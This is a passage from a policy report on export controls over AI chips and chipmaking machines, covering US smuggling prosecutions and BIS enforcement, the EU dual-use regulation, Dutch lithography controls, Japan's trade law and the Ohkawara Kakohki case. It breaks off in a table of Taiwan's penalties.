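If the allegations are true, the court cases give a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Lui ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If each server held eight chips, that is about $35,000 per chip. Where no chip count is available, the table uses this price to estimate one from the dollar value. The Florida count of exported chips comes from *Prosecutors Map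 Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

| Case | Value of the hardware | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Not used here | 400 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, including attempts | $160 million | 7,000 |
| Lui | $300 million | about 8,500 |
| Liaw and others, a few weeks of 2025 | $510 million | about 14,500 |
| Total | | about 30,400 |

The figure in the last row before the total may be too high, because servers with the newer B200 cost more than $281,000. It may also be far too low, because it leaves out everything the group allegedly diverted in the rest of 2024 and 2025. If all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, that case alone would account for about 71,000 chips.

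These figures make the low end of the think tank's range, 10,000 chips for the whole year, look doubtful. Lui's company, a Californian reseller, received $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms between January and October 2024, enough for about 5,000 chips at the same price. If it handled that many, a total of 10,000 would leave only about 5,000 for all other sellers. We can't tell from these cases whether the true number was closer to 50,000 or 300,000.

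### Officers and inspections abroad

BIS has broad powers to look for missing chips. Congress allows it to run undercover operations, demand company records, seize goods, and inspect buyers before it grants a licence and after delivery. It can use warrants and subpoenas inside the United States, but its officers abroad generally need the cooperation of the host government and the buyer.

BIS also had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in 2025, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS and its partners carry out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks in a typical recent year, in which an inspector visits the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. Those checks cover everything BIS controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts, in dozens of countries. BIS's whole budget was about $191 million a year in 2024 and 2025,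 well under half the value of the servers that prosecutors say one group diverted in a few weeks. Congress increased the budget to about $235 million for 2026.

More visits would help only if inspectors could tell real servers from replicas. The replicas in the Liaw case would have fooled an inspector who counted boxes, but not one who switched on a sample of the servers. The location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act could spare BIS many of these visits, because a chip that reported its position from China would reveal the diversion without an inspection.

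### Whether the penalties deter

Suppose a trader makes $3 million on an illegal sale of $10 million. The maximum civil penalty is $20 million, so if the trader cares only about money, the sale is worth the risk when the chance of paying that penalty is below

$3 million ÷ $20 million = 15%.

The actual chance of being caught is unknown, but the estimates above give a rough idea. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024 and as many again in 2025, the 30,400 chips in the table are about 11% of the total. At that rate, the expected penalty would be about $2.2 million, less than the profit. Counting everything the company in the Liaw case bought would raise the share to about 31% and the expected penalty to over $6 million. Whether the expected penalty exceeds the profit therefore depends on facts that nobody outside the smuggling networks knows. The calculation also assumes that everyone who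 is caught pays the maximum, which few defendants can. Dennis reports that a US attorney described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

The threat of prison makes smuggling less attractive to people within reach of American police, and their risk of getting caught grows with repeated shipments. A trader with a 5% chance of detection on each shipment has about a 64% chance of getting caught at least once in twenty shipments. But neither risk matters much to a financier in China who never travels to a country that might arrest him. Prosecutors say Shao financed the purchases and coordinated the shipments, and he is still free. Stiffer penalties would do little to deter people like him, but better detection could stop the servers before they reached China.

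Established companies have more to lose. They have assets to seize, records to subpoena and a business that depends on future licences. Officials believe penalties change how such companies behave. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said after the Applied Materials settlement that exporters "must follow the law or face stiff penalties". Applied Materials agreed to several audits and annual certifications, and the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there. Suppliers have also become warier of some customers. Oreskovic reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that his company had put Megaspeed on a list of customers it would not supply.

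Huang also testified that Nvidia could hardly control diversion by its "customer's customer's customer". He had an interest in saying so, but the Liaw case partly supports him. The server maker, Supermicro, audited its customer in August 2025, and prosecutors say its own co-founder was helping to deceive the auditors. Supermicro had broken export controls before (Fortune, 2026), and the earlier penalty evidently did not deter its co-founder, if the allegations are true. Prosecutors have not accused the company itself of wrongdoing in this case.

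It is too early to tell whether the recent prosecutions deter smuggling. The diversion described in the largest cases took place before the government announced the first of these prosecutions in November 2025, so they could not have deterred those defendants. A fall in the number of smuggled chips on sale in China, or a rise in their price compared with legal chips elsewhere, would be better evidence. Even these changes would need careful interpretation, because new supply from Huawei or Chinese import bans could also reduce demand for smuggled chips.

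The licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries may prevent more illegal exports than a higher fine would. BIS can now examine many buyers and refuse sales before the chips leave, instead of trying to trace servers already in China. BIS will still depend on local authorities to inspect warehouses and arrest suspects, within the limits of their own laws.

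## The European Union's dual-use regulation and the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines

One European Union regulation lists the controlled items for all 27 member states, but national officials decide on each licence and national courts punish violations. This split matters most in the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips.

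The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) replaced a 2009 regulation and applies directly in every member state. Its definition of dual-use items expressly includes anything that could help someone design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. Annex I is the common control list, and its categories and numbering largely match those of the American and British lists.

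An exporter needs a licence to send an Annex I item anywhere outside the Union, whereas the American requirement depends on the destination. For a few close partners, including Japan and the United States, a standing EU licence covers most of the list, so exporters don't have to apply for each sale. Shipments between member states need no licence, except for a short list of very sensitive items.

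### Catch-alls and national lists

Article 4 of the regulation is a catch-all for items not listed in Annex I. Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* lists three uses that trigger it: weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and use in certain military items. An exporter needs a licence if officials tell it that its goods may be for one of these uses. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the officials, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may extend the rule to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion. Italy and Latvia do so, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

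The military part of this catch-all may not apply to China. The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal decision of a body such as the EU Council or the UN Security Council, but the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration its leaders made in 1989. A company selling unlisted chips to a Chinese military laboratory could therefore argue that Article 4 doesn't cover the sale unless the laboratory's work concerns weapons of mass destruction.

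Article 5 adds a catch-all control on unlisted cyber-surveillance items that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It covers products specially designed for covert surveillance, such as a system that intercepts and analyses phone traffic. A general-purpose AI chip does not fit that description, even if police will use it to search intercepted calls.

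Article 9 allows a member state to require a licence for exports of an unlisted item, whatever its use, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state can keep a national list of such items. Once the Commission has published that list, Article 10 allows other member states to apply it to their own exporters. The Commission first published a compilation of these lists on 20 October 2023, according to the University of Liège (2023).

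Suppose a Dutch dealer sells a used deposition machine, which lays thin films of material on silicon, to a dealer in Germany who plans to send it to Shanghai. The machine is on the Dutch national list but not in Annex I. The sale to Germany needs no Dutch licence because the Dutch rules exempt transfers to other EU countries (Baker McKenzie, 2023). The export to Shanghai needs a German licence only if German officials find out about it in time and tell the dealer that the machine may be for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

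### National licences and penalties

The regulation leaves licensing decisions to national authorities. The EU's treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, and officials often judge a buyer using intelligence that their government would not share with the 26 others. Two countries can therefore reach different decisions about the same customer. Governments must inform each other of refusals. A government that wants to approve a sale another recently refused must first consult the government that refused it, but can still approve the sale.

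Each country also sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". In the Netherlands, an unlicensed export is an economic offence. Deliberate violations carry up to six years in prison, compared with 20 in the United States, or a fine, which was ordinarily capped at €103,000 in 2024. Courts can impose higher fines when the goods are valuable, and for a company the limit can rise to 10% of annual turnover. ASML, whose turnover was about €28 billion in 2024, could in theory be fined up to about €2.8 billion.

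### AI chips on the EU list

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), adopted on 8 September 2025, replaced the whole of Annex I. The new list took effect on 15 November. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more, and entry 4A507 covers computers that contain such a chip.

**An H100 therefore needs a licence to leave the Union.** Its TPP is 15,832, more than two and a half times the threshold. The EU calculates TPP the same way as the United States but has a higher threshold and no test for performance density.

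| Chip | TPP | On the American list (3A090)? | On the EU list (3A501.a.16)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Yes | No |
| A quarter of an H100, sold as a separate chip | 3,958 | Yes, because of its density | No |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | No | No |

A designer could thus avoid the EU entry by splitting a large chip into smaller ones, a tactic the American density test is meant to prevent. The entry also seems to contain a drafting mistake. One of its examples of the threshold, 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, is correct, since 750 × 8 = 6,000. The other is 300 trillion at 16 bits, but 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the American threshold. The drafters seem to have adapted an American text and updated only one of its examples. This could confuse an exporter of A100s, which run at 312 trillion, although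 the limit is clearly 6,000.

Servers with eight H100s were already on the list because Annex I includes the Wassenaar limit for computers. The new entries added individual H100 chips and servers full of B300s.

These controls barely restrict the hypothetical order of a hundred servers, because the EU has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or the headquarters test. The servers go from Taiwan to Malaysia and never enter the Union. The Dutch trader that arranges the sale is brokering listed items, but it needs a licence only if officials have warned it of one of the uses in Article 4. If the trader knows of such a use, it must report it to them. The regulation also does not treat renting out computing power as an export. It covers the electronic transmission of software and technology, but a Chinese company that rents H100s in Amsterdam receives only the results of its own calculations.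 The operator of the chips may still need an American licence under the November 2026 rule.

### Quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and the missing consensus

The 2025 update also added quantum computers, with the same limits on qubits and error rates as the British list. It also covers related equipment and materials, such as refrigerators that can hold a temperature of 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours with a given cooling power, and silicon stripped of nearly all of one isotope. The Commission also listed certain chipmaking machines for lithography, etching and deposition, electron microscopes suited to copying a chip's design, and technology for making gate-all-around transistors.

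Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed to control most of these items, and Russia could block additions. Seven member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, had responded with national lists that differed in wording and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The Commission wanted to replace these lists, but the regulation ties changes in Annex I to commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes or treaties.

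The European Commission (2025) got around this by arguing in its explanatory memorandum that its powers cover commitments states have made as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, even if the Arrangement has not yet added them to its own list. On 23 May 2025 the member states had told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

This reads the regulation broadly. The Arrangement as a whole had not agreed to the controls, and Cyprus is not even a member. But every EU government had consented, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected within the two months allowed. An exporter could still ask a court whether a promise among 27 governments counts as a commitment under a regime with 42 members. The Commission's 2026 update again included such commitments.

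The 2025 update changed little for Dutch exporters because the Netherlands already had matching entries for AI chips and quantum computers on a national list. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), an order in the Dutch government gazette, withdrew that list. According to the order, only two of the products were new to Dutch controls, and the government knew of no Dutch company that made or exported them.

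### What makes a lithography machine controlled

The Netherlands had begun its own controls on chipmaking machines two years earlier. The trade minister signed the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) on 23 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It required a licence for certain lithography and deposition machines and related software and technology. ASML's most advanced extreme ultraviolet machines already needed a licence. ASML identified the newly controlled lithography machines as its NXT:2000i and later immersion systems in a statement reproduced by TechPowerUp (2023).

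Immersion machines escape the Wassenaar entry on lithography because its formula puts their smallest feature at about 50 nanometres, above the limit of 45. The Dutch kept the limit and changed a constant in the formula from 0.35 to 0.25:

minimum feature size = 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 35.7 nanometres

The lower constant is close to the physical limit for a single exposure, so it describes what the best factories can do with the machine. A "dry" machine, which has air instead of water between the lens and the silicon, has a numerical aperture of about 0.93. The same formula gives 51.9 nanometres for the dry machine, so the machine remains uncontrolled.

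A second test separates newer immersion machines from older ones by "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a machine can line up a new pattern with one already printed on the same wafer. When a chipmaker exposes a layer several times to get finer features, a second pattern that lands a few nanometres off can ruin the circuit. Overlay therefore shows how well a machine can make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet light.

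The 2023 Dutch order covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. In September 2024 the government extended the licence requirement to machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, which include ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i. The machines covered by the 2023 order have been in Annex I of the EU regulation since November 2025, but those added in 2024 are still only on the Dutch list.

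| Lithography machine | Smallest feature by the new formula | Overlay | Where it is listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet | Not needed, as the wavelength is below 193 nm | Any | Annex I |
| Newer immersion, such as the NXT:2000i | 35.7 nm | 1.50 nm or less | Annex I |
| Older immersion, such as the NXT:1980i | 35.7 nm | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch list only |
| Dry, 193 nm | 51.9 nm | Any | Neither |

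Another extension of the Dutch controls took effect on 1 April 2025. The current list covers much more than lithography, including equipment that finds defects of 21 nanometres or less and machines that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium one layer of atoms at a time. It also covers equipment designed to make a controlled immersion machine process at least 1% more wafers per hour.

### From machines to AI chips

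One machine can help to make a very large number of chips. Suppose an immersion machine exposes 250 wafers an hour for 6,000 hours a year, and each finished wafer needs 60 exposures. Its yearly output is

250 × 6,000 ÷ 60 = 25,000 wafers.

A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so the machine could do the lithography for 1.5 million chips a year, before accounting for defects. That is more than ten times the central estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. A 1% improvement in the machine's output would add 15,000 chips a year, which helps explain why the Dutch control such upgrades.

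Actual output in China is far lower, as the BIS estimate for Huawei suggests. Factories also need many other machines, and many of the chips they make are defective. But the calculation shows why officials would rather stop one machine than search for thousands of chips. A lithography machine is also much harder to smuggle, since it fills several lorries and depends on ASML's engineers and spare parts.

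The weakness of machine controls is that they come late. When the Dutch order took effect, the Chinese foundry SMIC was already using immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. A new licence requirement does not recover those machines, though controls on software, technology and upgrades can make it harder to get more out of them.

### Dutch security or American pressure

The Dutch government has consistently presented the controls as its own decision. In *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), it argued that advanced chips can make a key contribution to military applications, that the country's leading position gives it an extra responsibility, and that the measure was "country-neutral". When trade minister Reinette Klever announced the 2025 extension, she spoke of "increased security risks" from uncontrolled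 exports, according to the government announcement *Klever* (2025).

These statements cannot establish why the government acted. Article 9 allows a national control only for public security or human rights, so the government had to give a security reason whatever its motive. In a letter to parliament, it said that it had reached its own conclusion from developments in the technology, but also that its talks with international partners had pointed to the same need. The Dutch trade magazine Computable more bluntly called the measure the result of a geopolitical power game.

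The technical details support Computable's account. The Dutch overlay limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres match the American ones. In October 2023, the United States claimed authority over exports of the older immersion machines to advanced Chinese factories, and the Dutch brought the same machines under their own licensing eleven months later. The Dutch government announced this step in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) on 6 September 2024, the same day that BIS published its own rule on chipmaking equipment, the one that referred to "international partners".

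In public, both governments have described allies acting in parallel. The Dutch security concern may well be sincere, but American pressure seems to have largely determined when the Dutch government acted and how far its controls went. Taking over the licensing of the older machines also gave the Dutch some independence, because their officials could decide case by case. The 2024 announcement stressed that the measure was "not an export ban".

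The MATCH Act, a US bill, now threatens that independence. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated after talks in Washington in June 2026. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that by November his government was calling the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) describes a formal rejection that cited sovereignty and the economic risk.

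The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress. According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), the letter warned that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect. The warning has some merit, because China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and those sales help pay for research on the next generation of machines. A cut-off would also give Chinese toolmakers customers who now buy from ASML. On the other hand, every immersion machine ASML sells to China adds to the country's capacity for years, and Dutch members of parliament have an obvious interest in one of the Netherlands' largest companies.

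### A European power over exports

The Dutch cabinet has also opposed the bill in Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten wants Europe to decide "our own economic future" (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). Under the present regulation, however, the Dutch trade minister, rather than Europe, decides whether ASML may sell a machine to a Chinese factory.

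Supporters of giving the EU more power over export controls point out that it is already responsible for trade policy, so only it can answer American or Chinese pressure with tariffs. Different national rules also distort competition within the single market, since a company in a country without a control can sell products that companies in a neighbouring country cannot.

The case against a common European decision starts from national security, which the treaties reserve to the member states. Dutch officials know ASML's machines far better than the Commission does, and they can change a national list with a ministerial order. A common decision would also involve governments with other interests. A government seeking Chinese investment might oppose blocking an export, while one that depended on American protection might oppose allowing it. The Netherlands could lose control over its most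 valuable technology without getting a firm European position in return.

In the 2025 update, the member states were willing to accept a common list but kept licensing decisions for themselves, and the Commission relied on the consent of all 27. Russia can no longer block an addition to the EU list, but any EU government probably can if the Commission keeps relying on unanimous consent.

An easy next step would be to move the older immersion machines from the Dutch list to Annex I, which would make the control EU-wide. This would affect other member states little, since ASML is the only European company that makes such machines. The US government would still take its complaints to the Dutch government, because the Dutch trade minister would still decide each licence.

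## Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act

Japan controls dual-use exports under a 1949 law that also covers foreign payments and investment. The law matters mainly for chipmaking equipment. Japan makes few advanced AI chips, but companies such as Tokyo Electron, Screen and Lasertec supply many of the machines that chip factories need in addition to ASML's.

### Free trade with exceptions

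Article 1 of the *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 1949) makes free trade the basic principle and allows only "the minimum necessary controls". Under Article 48, the main exception for goods, an exporter needs a licence from the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry to send certain goods to certain regions if the cabinet has found that such exports would interfere with international peace and security. Article 25 applies the same rule to technology used to design, make or operate the goods. A Japanese engineer may need a licence to email a controlled design to Shanghai, or to hand it to someone visiting Tokyo from Shanghai.

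Japan's control lists are in government orders rather than in the Act itself. *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025), a presentation by the trade ministry (METI), explains that the cabinet lists goods in one order and technologies in another, and that ministerial orders give the technical details. The list of goods has 15 numbered rows, most of which follow international regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Row 7 covers electronics and row 8 covers computers. A further row, row 16, is the catch-all control.

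The Act also covers some business outside Japan. If a Japanese trader arranged the sale of a hundred servers from Taiwan to Malaysia, Article 25 would let the cabinet require a licence, even if the servers never entered Japan. But Japan has no general reexport control like the American one. According to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, the 2023 rules on chipmaking equipment don't cover a machine that a foreign buyer later sends on to a third country, though METI may ask the exporter to report such a resale.

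Renting out computing power is not an export of goods, so Article 48 does not cover it. But Article 25 lets the government require a licence for services to non-residents if unrestricted trade in them would keep Japan from contributing to international peace efforts. Under that wording, Japan could probably control the rental of H100s in Osaka to a company in Shanghai without a new statute, while it is disputed whether the US government can do the same. METI's amendments of 2025 and 2026 do not include such a control. Article 25 would not cover rentals to the Shanghai company's Tokyo branch, because the Act treats a foreign company's office in Japan as a resident.

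### The catch-all reform of October 2025

Japan has had a catch-all control for weapons of mass destruction since 2002, but its control for conventional weapons was much weaker. For most destinations, an exporter of unlisted goods needed a licence only if METI sent it a notice. According to CISTEC (2025), a Japanese research centre on trade controls, this penalised careful companies. Some consulted METI about a doubtful sale and received a notice requiring them to apply for a licence, while competitors that never asked could go ahead with similar sales.

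METI decided to change the system after investigators found Japanese machine tools and electronic components in the production of weapons used by Russia in Ukraine. Since 9 October 2025, exporters have had to check the use and the user themselves for six categories of unlisted goods:

- machine tools
- integrated circuits
- aircraft and their parts
- radio navigation equipment
- other navigation equipment
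- inspection equipment

Exporters must apply for a licence if they learn that the goods are for developing conventional weapons, or if the buyer's background raises that concern. To help them, METI publishes a list of foreign organisations. The list has 835 entries in 15 countries and regions, according to MLex's *Japan adds 87 entities to export control list over WMD, arms concerns* (2025). Exporters may supply a listed organisation without a licence if the goods are evidently not for weapons, and METI stresses that the list is not an embargo list.

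The reform also affects exports to 27 trusted countries known as Group A, including the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands. These exports had been exempt from the catch-all controls. METI can now require a licence for a particular shipment, mainly to stop buyers from routing goods through a trusted country. Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore are not in Group A.

Suppose a Japanese dealer wants to sell Nvidia H20 chips, which are below the listing threshold, to a Chinese institute that designs military drones. The dealer must now apply for a licence if customs classifies the chips under a code that METI has designated. The EU's military catch-all may not cover such a sale because it depends on a formal arms embargo. But the Japanese categories include integrated circuits and not computers, so the dealer might avoid the licence requirement by selling complete servers, unless METI sent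 a notice. Selling either chips or servers to a Chinese company that trains commercial language models would not ordinarily trigger the control.

### Prison, fines and export bans

The table gives the maximum penalties for an unlicensed export, according to the official translation of the Act as amended to 2022.

| Goods or technology | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controlled items | 7 years in prison and ¥20 million | ¥700 million |
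| Items closely linked to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery | 10 years in prison and ¥30 million | ¥1 billion |

In every case the fine can rise to five times the value of the goods if that is more. AI chips are probably ordinary items for this purpose. If a company exported the hundred servers from Japan illegally, at the $281,000 each that an American reseller paid in one smuggling case, the maximum fine would be

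5 × 100 × $281,000 = $140.5 million.

The maximum American civil penalty would be two-fifths of that. But BIS can impose its penalty without proving intent, while a Japanese fine requires a criminal conviction, and Japanese criminal law generally punishes only intentional acts. In lesser cases, METI can use its administrative powers to ban a company from exporting for up to three years and bar the responsible managers from doing the same work at another company during the ban.

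### Twenty-three kinds of chipmaking equipment

On 23 May 2023, METI added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to the export control list, effective 23 July. It needed only a ministerial order because the cabinet's list already had a heading for such equipment. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* gives the number in each category. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), written for a company that sells compliance software, gives examples.

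| Step in chipmaking | Kinds listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that plate cobalt or build films one layer of atoms at a time |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines; coating machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography |
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Etching | 3 | Machines that cut deep, narrow holes |
| Annealing | 1 | Machines that heat thin films to remove gaps |
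| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check the masks used in EUV lithography |

Japan does not make EUV lithography machines, but factories that use them rely on Japanese coating and inspection equipment. The control-list entries for this equipment probably made little immediate difference to China, which could not import EUV machines anyway. The entries on deposition, etching and immersion lithography mattered more, because Chinese factories already used such equipment to make advanced chips.

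Japan's 2023 controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment cover every destination and name no country. According to CISTEC's summary of the draft, *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), the trade minister said Japan wanted to prevent military use of advanced chips and supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement, and had taken other countries' recent controls into account. Hogan Lovells adds that the government denied aligning itself with the United States. However, Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that the United States had asked Japan and the Netherlands for similar steps, under a headline describing the controls as made with exports to China in mind.

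The two accounts are compatible. Japan had a security reason to control the machines, and American pressure helps explain why it acted when it did. Applying the rule to all destinations also follows the approach of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which METI (2024) contrasts with Cold War controls aimed at the communist bloc. It also gave China less reason to complain of discrimination.

The type of export licence Japan requires depends on the destination. For 42 countries and regions, exporters can use bulk licences, which cover many shipments without a separate application for each contract. According to Hamamoto, these destinations are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement other than Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. For China and roughly 160 other destinations, exporters generally need an individual licence. Hogan Lovells describes a narrower bulk licence that can cover China,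 but only for repeat sales to a customer with which the exporter has a continuing relationship.

A deposition machine for a TSMC factory in Taiwan can therefore leave Japan under a licence the exporter already holds. If the same machine were going to a new customer in Shanghai, METI would examine the contract, the user and drawings of the factory layout before deciding whether to approve the sale.

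China took about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment in each of the three quarters after the rule took effect, according to Japanese customs data. In the first quarter of 2024, exports to China, including parts and machines for making flat screens, were 82% higher than a year earlier. Chinese factories were buying large amounts of uncontrolled equipment for making older kinds of chips, and some may also have been stockpiling in case of further restrictions. The customs categories are much broader than METI's 23 entries, so sales of the controlled machines could have fallen sharply even as the total rose. But the figures show that the measure left most of the trade open, including sales that help China expand its chip industry.

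On 3 July 2023, less than three weeks before the Japanese rule took effect, China announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and in optical equipment. The timing suggests a response to the controls on chipmaking machines, but the requirements applied to all countries. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users, or for any use that would strengthen Japan's military. That ban followed a dispute over Taiwan, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to machine controls alone.

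### AI chips on the Japanese list

Japan's export control list has included advanced AI chips since 28 May 2025. An amendment in September 2024 had already added quantum computers and technology for gate-all-around transistors. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) records the new entry for AI chips in row 7, which covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000 that can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A companion entry in row 8 covers computers that contain such a chip.

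The condition on data links had the same weakness that the United States removed from its own rule in October 2023. Nvidia's H800 has the same TPP as the H100, but its slower links would have kept it off the Japanese list. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) shows a rewritten entry, in force since 14 February 2026, that uses only TPP.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Main links (GB/s) | Listed from May 2025? | Listed since February 2026? |
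|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | No | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Japan's threshold is now the same as the EU's. Like the EU, Japan has no test for performance density, so a designer could still avoid the entry by splitting a large chip into smaller ones.

The 2025 amendment also added controls on equipment that makes a controlled immersion machine process at least 1% more wafers per hour, a test the Dutch also use. Another new control covers imprint machines that can align patterns to within 4 nanometres. Imprint machines stamp a pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it with light. The Japanese company Canon sells them as a cheaper way to make fine circuits, so this control applies to a domestic product that could partly replace ASML's machines.

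METI now also requires companies to report plans to transfer abroad certain technologies that are not on the list, such as those for making photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. METI's *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025) presents this reporting as the start of a dialogue, but officials can require a licence if they still have concerns. Hamamoto found no new amendment to the chip controls by 6 November 2026. Proposals published in October 2026 would make smaller changes, such as renaming an entry for test equipment.

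### The Ohkawara Kakohki case

In March 2020 Tokyo police arrested the president of Ohkawara Kakohki and two of his colleagues. The company, based in Yokohama, makes spray dryers, which turn liquids into powder for products such as instant coffee and medicines. Police accused the men of exporting a dryer to China without a licence, and later added a similar accusation over a sale to South Korea.

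Someone could use a spray dryer to turn dangerous bacteria into a powder for a weapon. To do this safely, the operator must be able to kill the germs inside without taking the machine apart. Japan therefore controlled dryers that could undergo sterilisation or *sakkin*, literally "killing germs", in place. The ministerial order did not make clear how many germs had to be killed, or how. Police argued that heating the empty dryer would kill some bacteria, and that this was enough. The company replied that parts of the machine never became hot enough.

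The men spent months in detention while judges repeatedly refused bail. One of them, Shizuo Aishima, developed stomach cancer and died in February 2021 with the charges still pending. Prosecutors dropped the case that July, days before the trial. The company and the men's families sued, and a police officer who had worked on the investigation testified that it was fabricated. The Tokyo District Court found in December 2023 that the investigation and indictment were unlawful. The Tokyo High Court agreed in May 2025 and ordered the national and Tokyo governments to pay about ¥166 million.

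According to METI, the High Court also found it reasonable to interpret *sakkin* in line with the Australia Group, the regime on chemical and biological weapons from which Japan had taken the control. The group's rule concerns disinfection with chemicals, so heating an empty dryer was not enough. In November 2025 METI replaced *sakkin* with the ordinary Japanese word for disinfection and specified that it must involve chemicals.

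A clearer definition would have made the police's theory much harder to sustain, but vague wording was only part of the problem. METI officials initially doubted the police's interpretation, but investigators pressed on. The men were then in effect punished by long detention before any court had considered whether the dryers were on the list. Requiring prosecutors to get a reasoned classification from METI before making arrests might have protected the men better than new wording alone.

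The entry for AI chips is less open to this problem because it sets a numerical limit, but METI's guidance contains the same mistake as the EU entry. One of its examples of a TPP of 6,000 works out at only 4,800. The entry clearly sets the limit at 6,000, so the seller of an A100, whose TPP falls between the two figures, should be safe, but having the better reading of the rule did not protect Ohkawara's managers. The October 2025 catch-all leaves more room for dispute, since a company and the police can disagree about whether a customer's background should have raised concern.

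## Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act and the control of chip foundries

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and many of the servers that use them, but it has relied largely on American law to keep them out of China. Its own Foreign Trade Act took effect in 1993 and has barely dealt with AI hardware. In 2026, after several smuggling cases, the government began working to change that.

### Strategic high-tech commodities

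Article 11 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) makes free trade the default, as Japan's law does. The main exception is Article 13, which bans the export of strategic high-tech commodities (Taiwan's term for strategic items) without a licence. Exporters must truthfully declare the end use and end user, and need permission to change either.

The Act leaves it to the ministry to announce which goods these are. A presentation for Japanese companies by Taiwan's trade bureau, 経済部国際貿易局's *戦略ハイテク物資(Strategic High-Tech Commodities、SHTC)輸出入の規定と実務*, describes four groups:

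- items on the dual-use and military control lists
- sensitive goods bound for North Korea or Iran
- goods that a foreign government let Taiwan import only with a Taiwanese import certificate
- anything else that may be for military uses such as making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles (the catch-all)

Taiwan took most of its control list from the EU's. The ministry revises it every year to keep up with the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar regimes, and allows 60 days for comment, according to the Taipei Times (2025). This lets Taiwan follow the Arrangement's list without being a member, but it also copies the list's weaknesses, such as a computer limit that does not cover servers full of Nvidia's B300 chips. The EU has since closed that gap with a threshold based on total processing performance (TPP), but in June 2026 Taiwan was still considering a computing-power threshold,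 according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制* (2026).

The penalty for an unlicensed export depends on where the goods go.

| Destination | Maximum penalty under the Act |
|---|---|
| "Restricted region" | Five years in prison and a fine of NT$3 million, plus a one-year trading ban or loss of trading registration |
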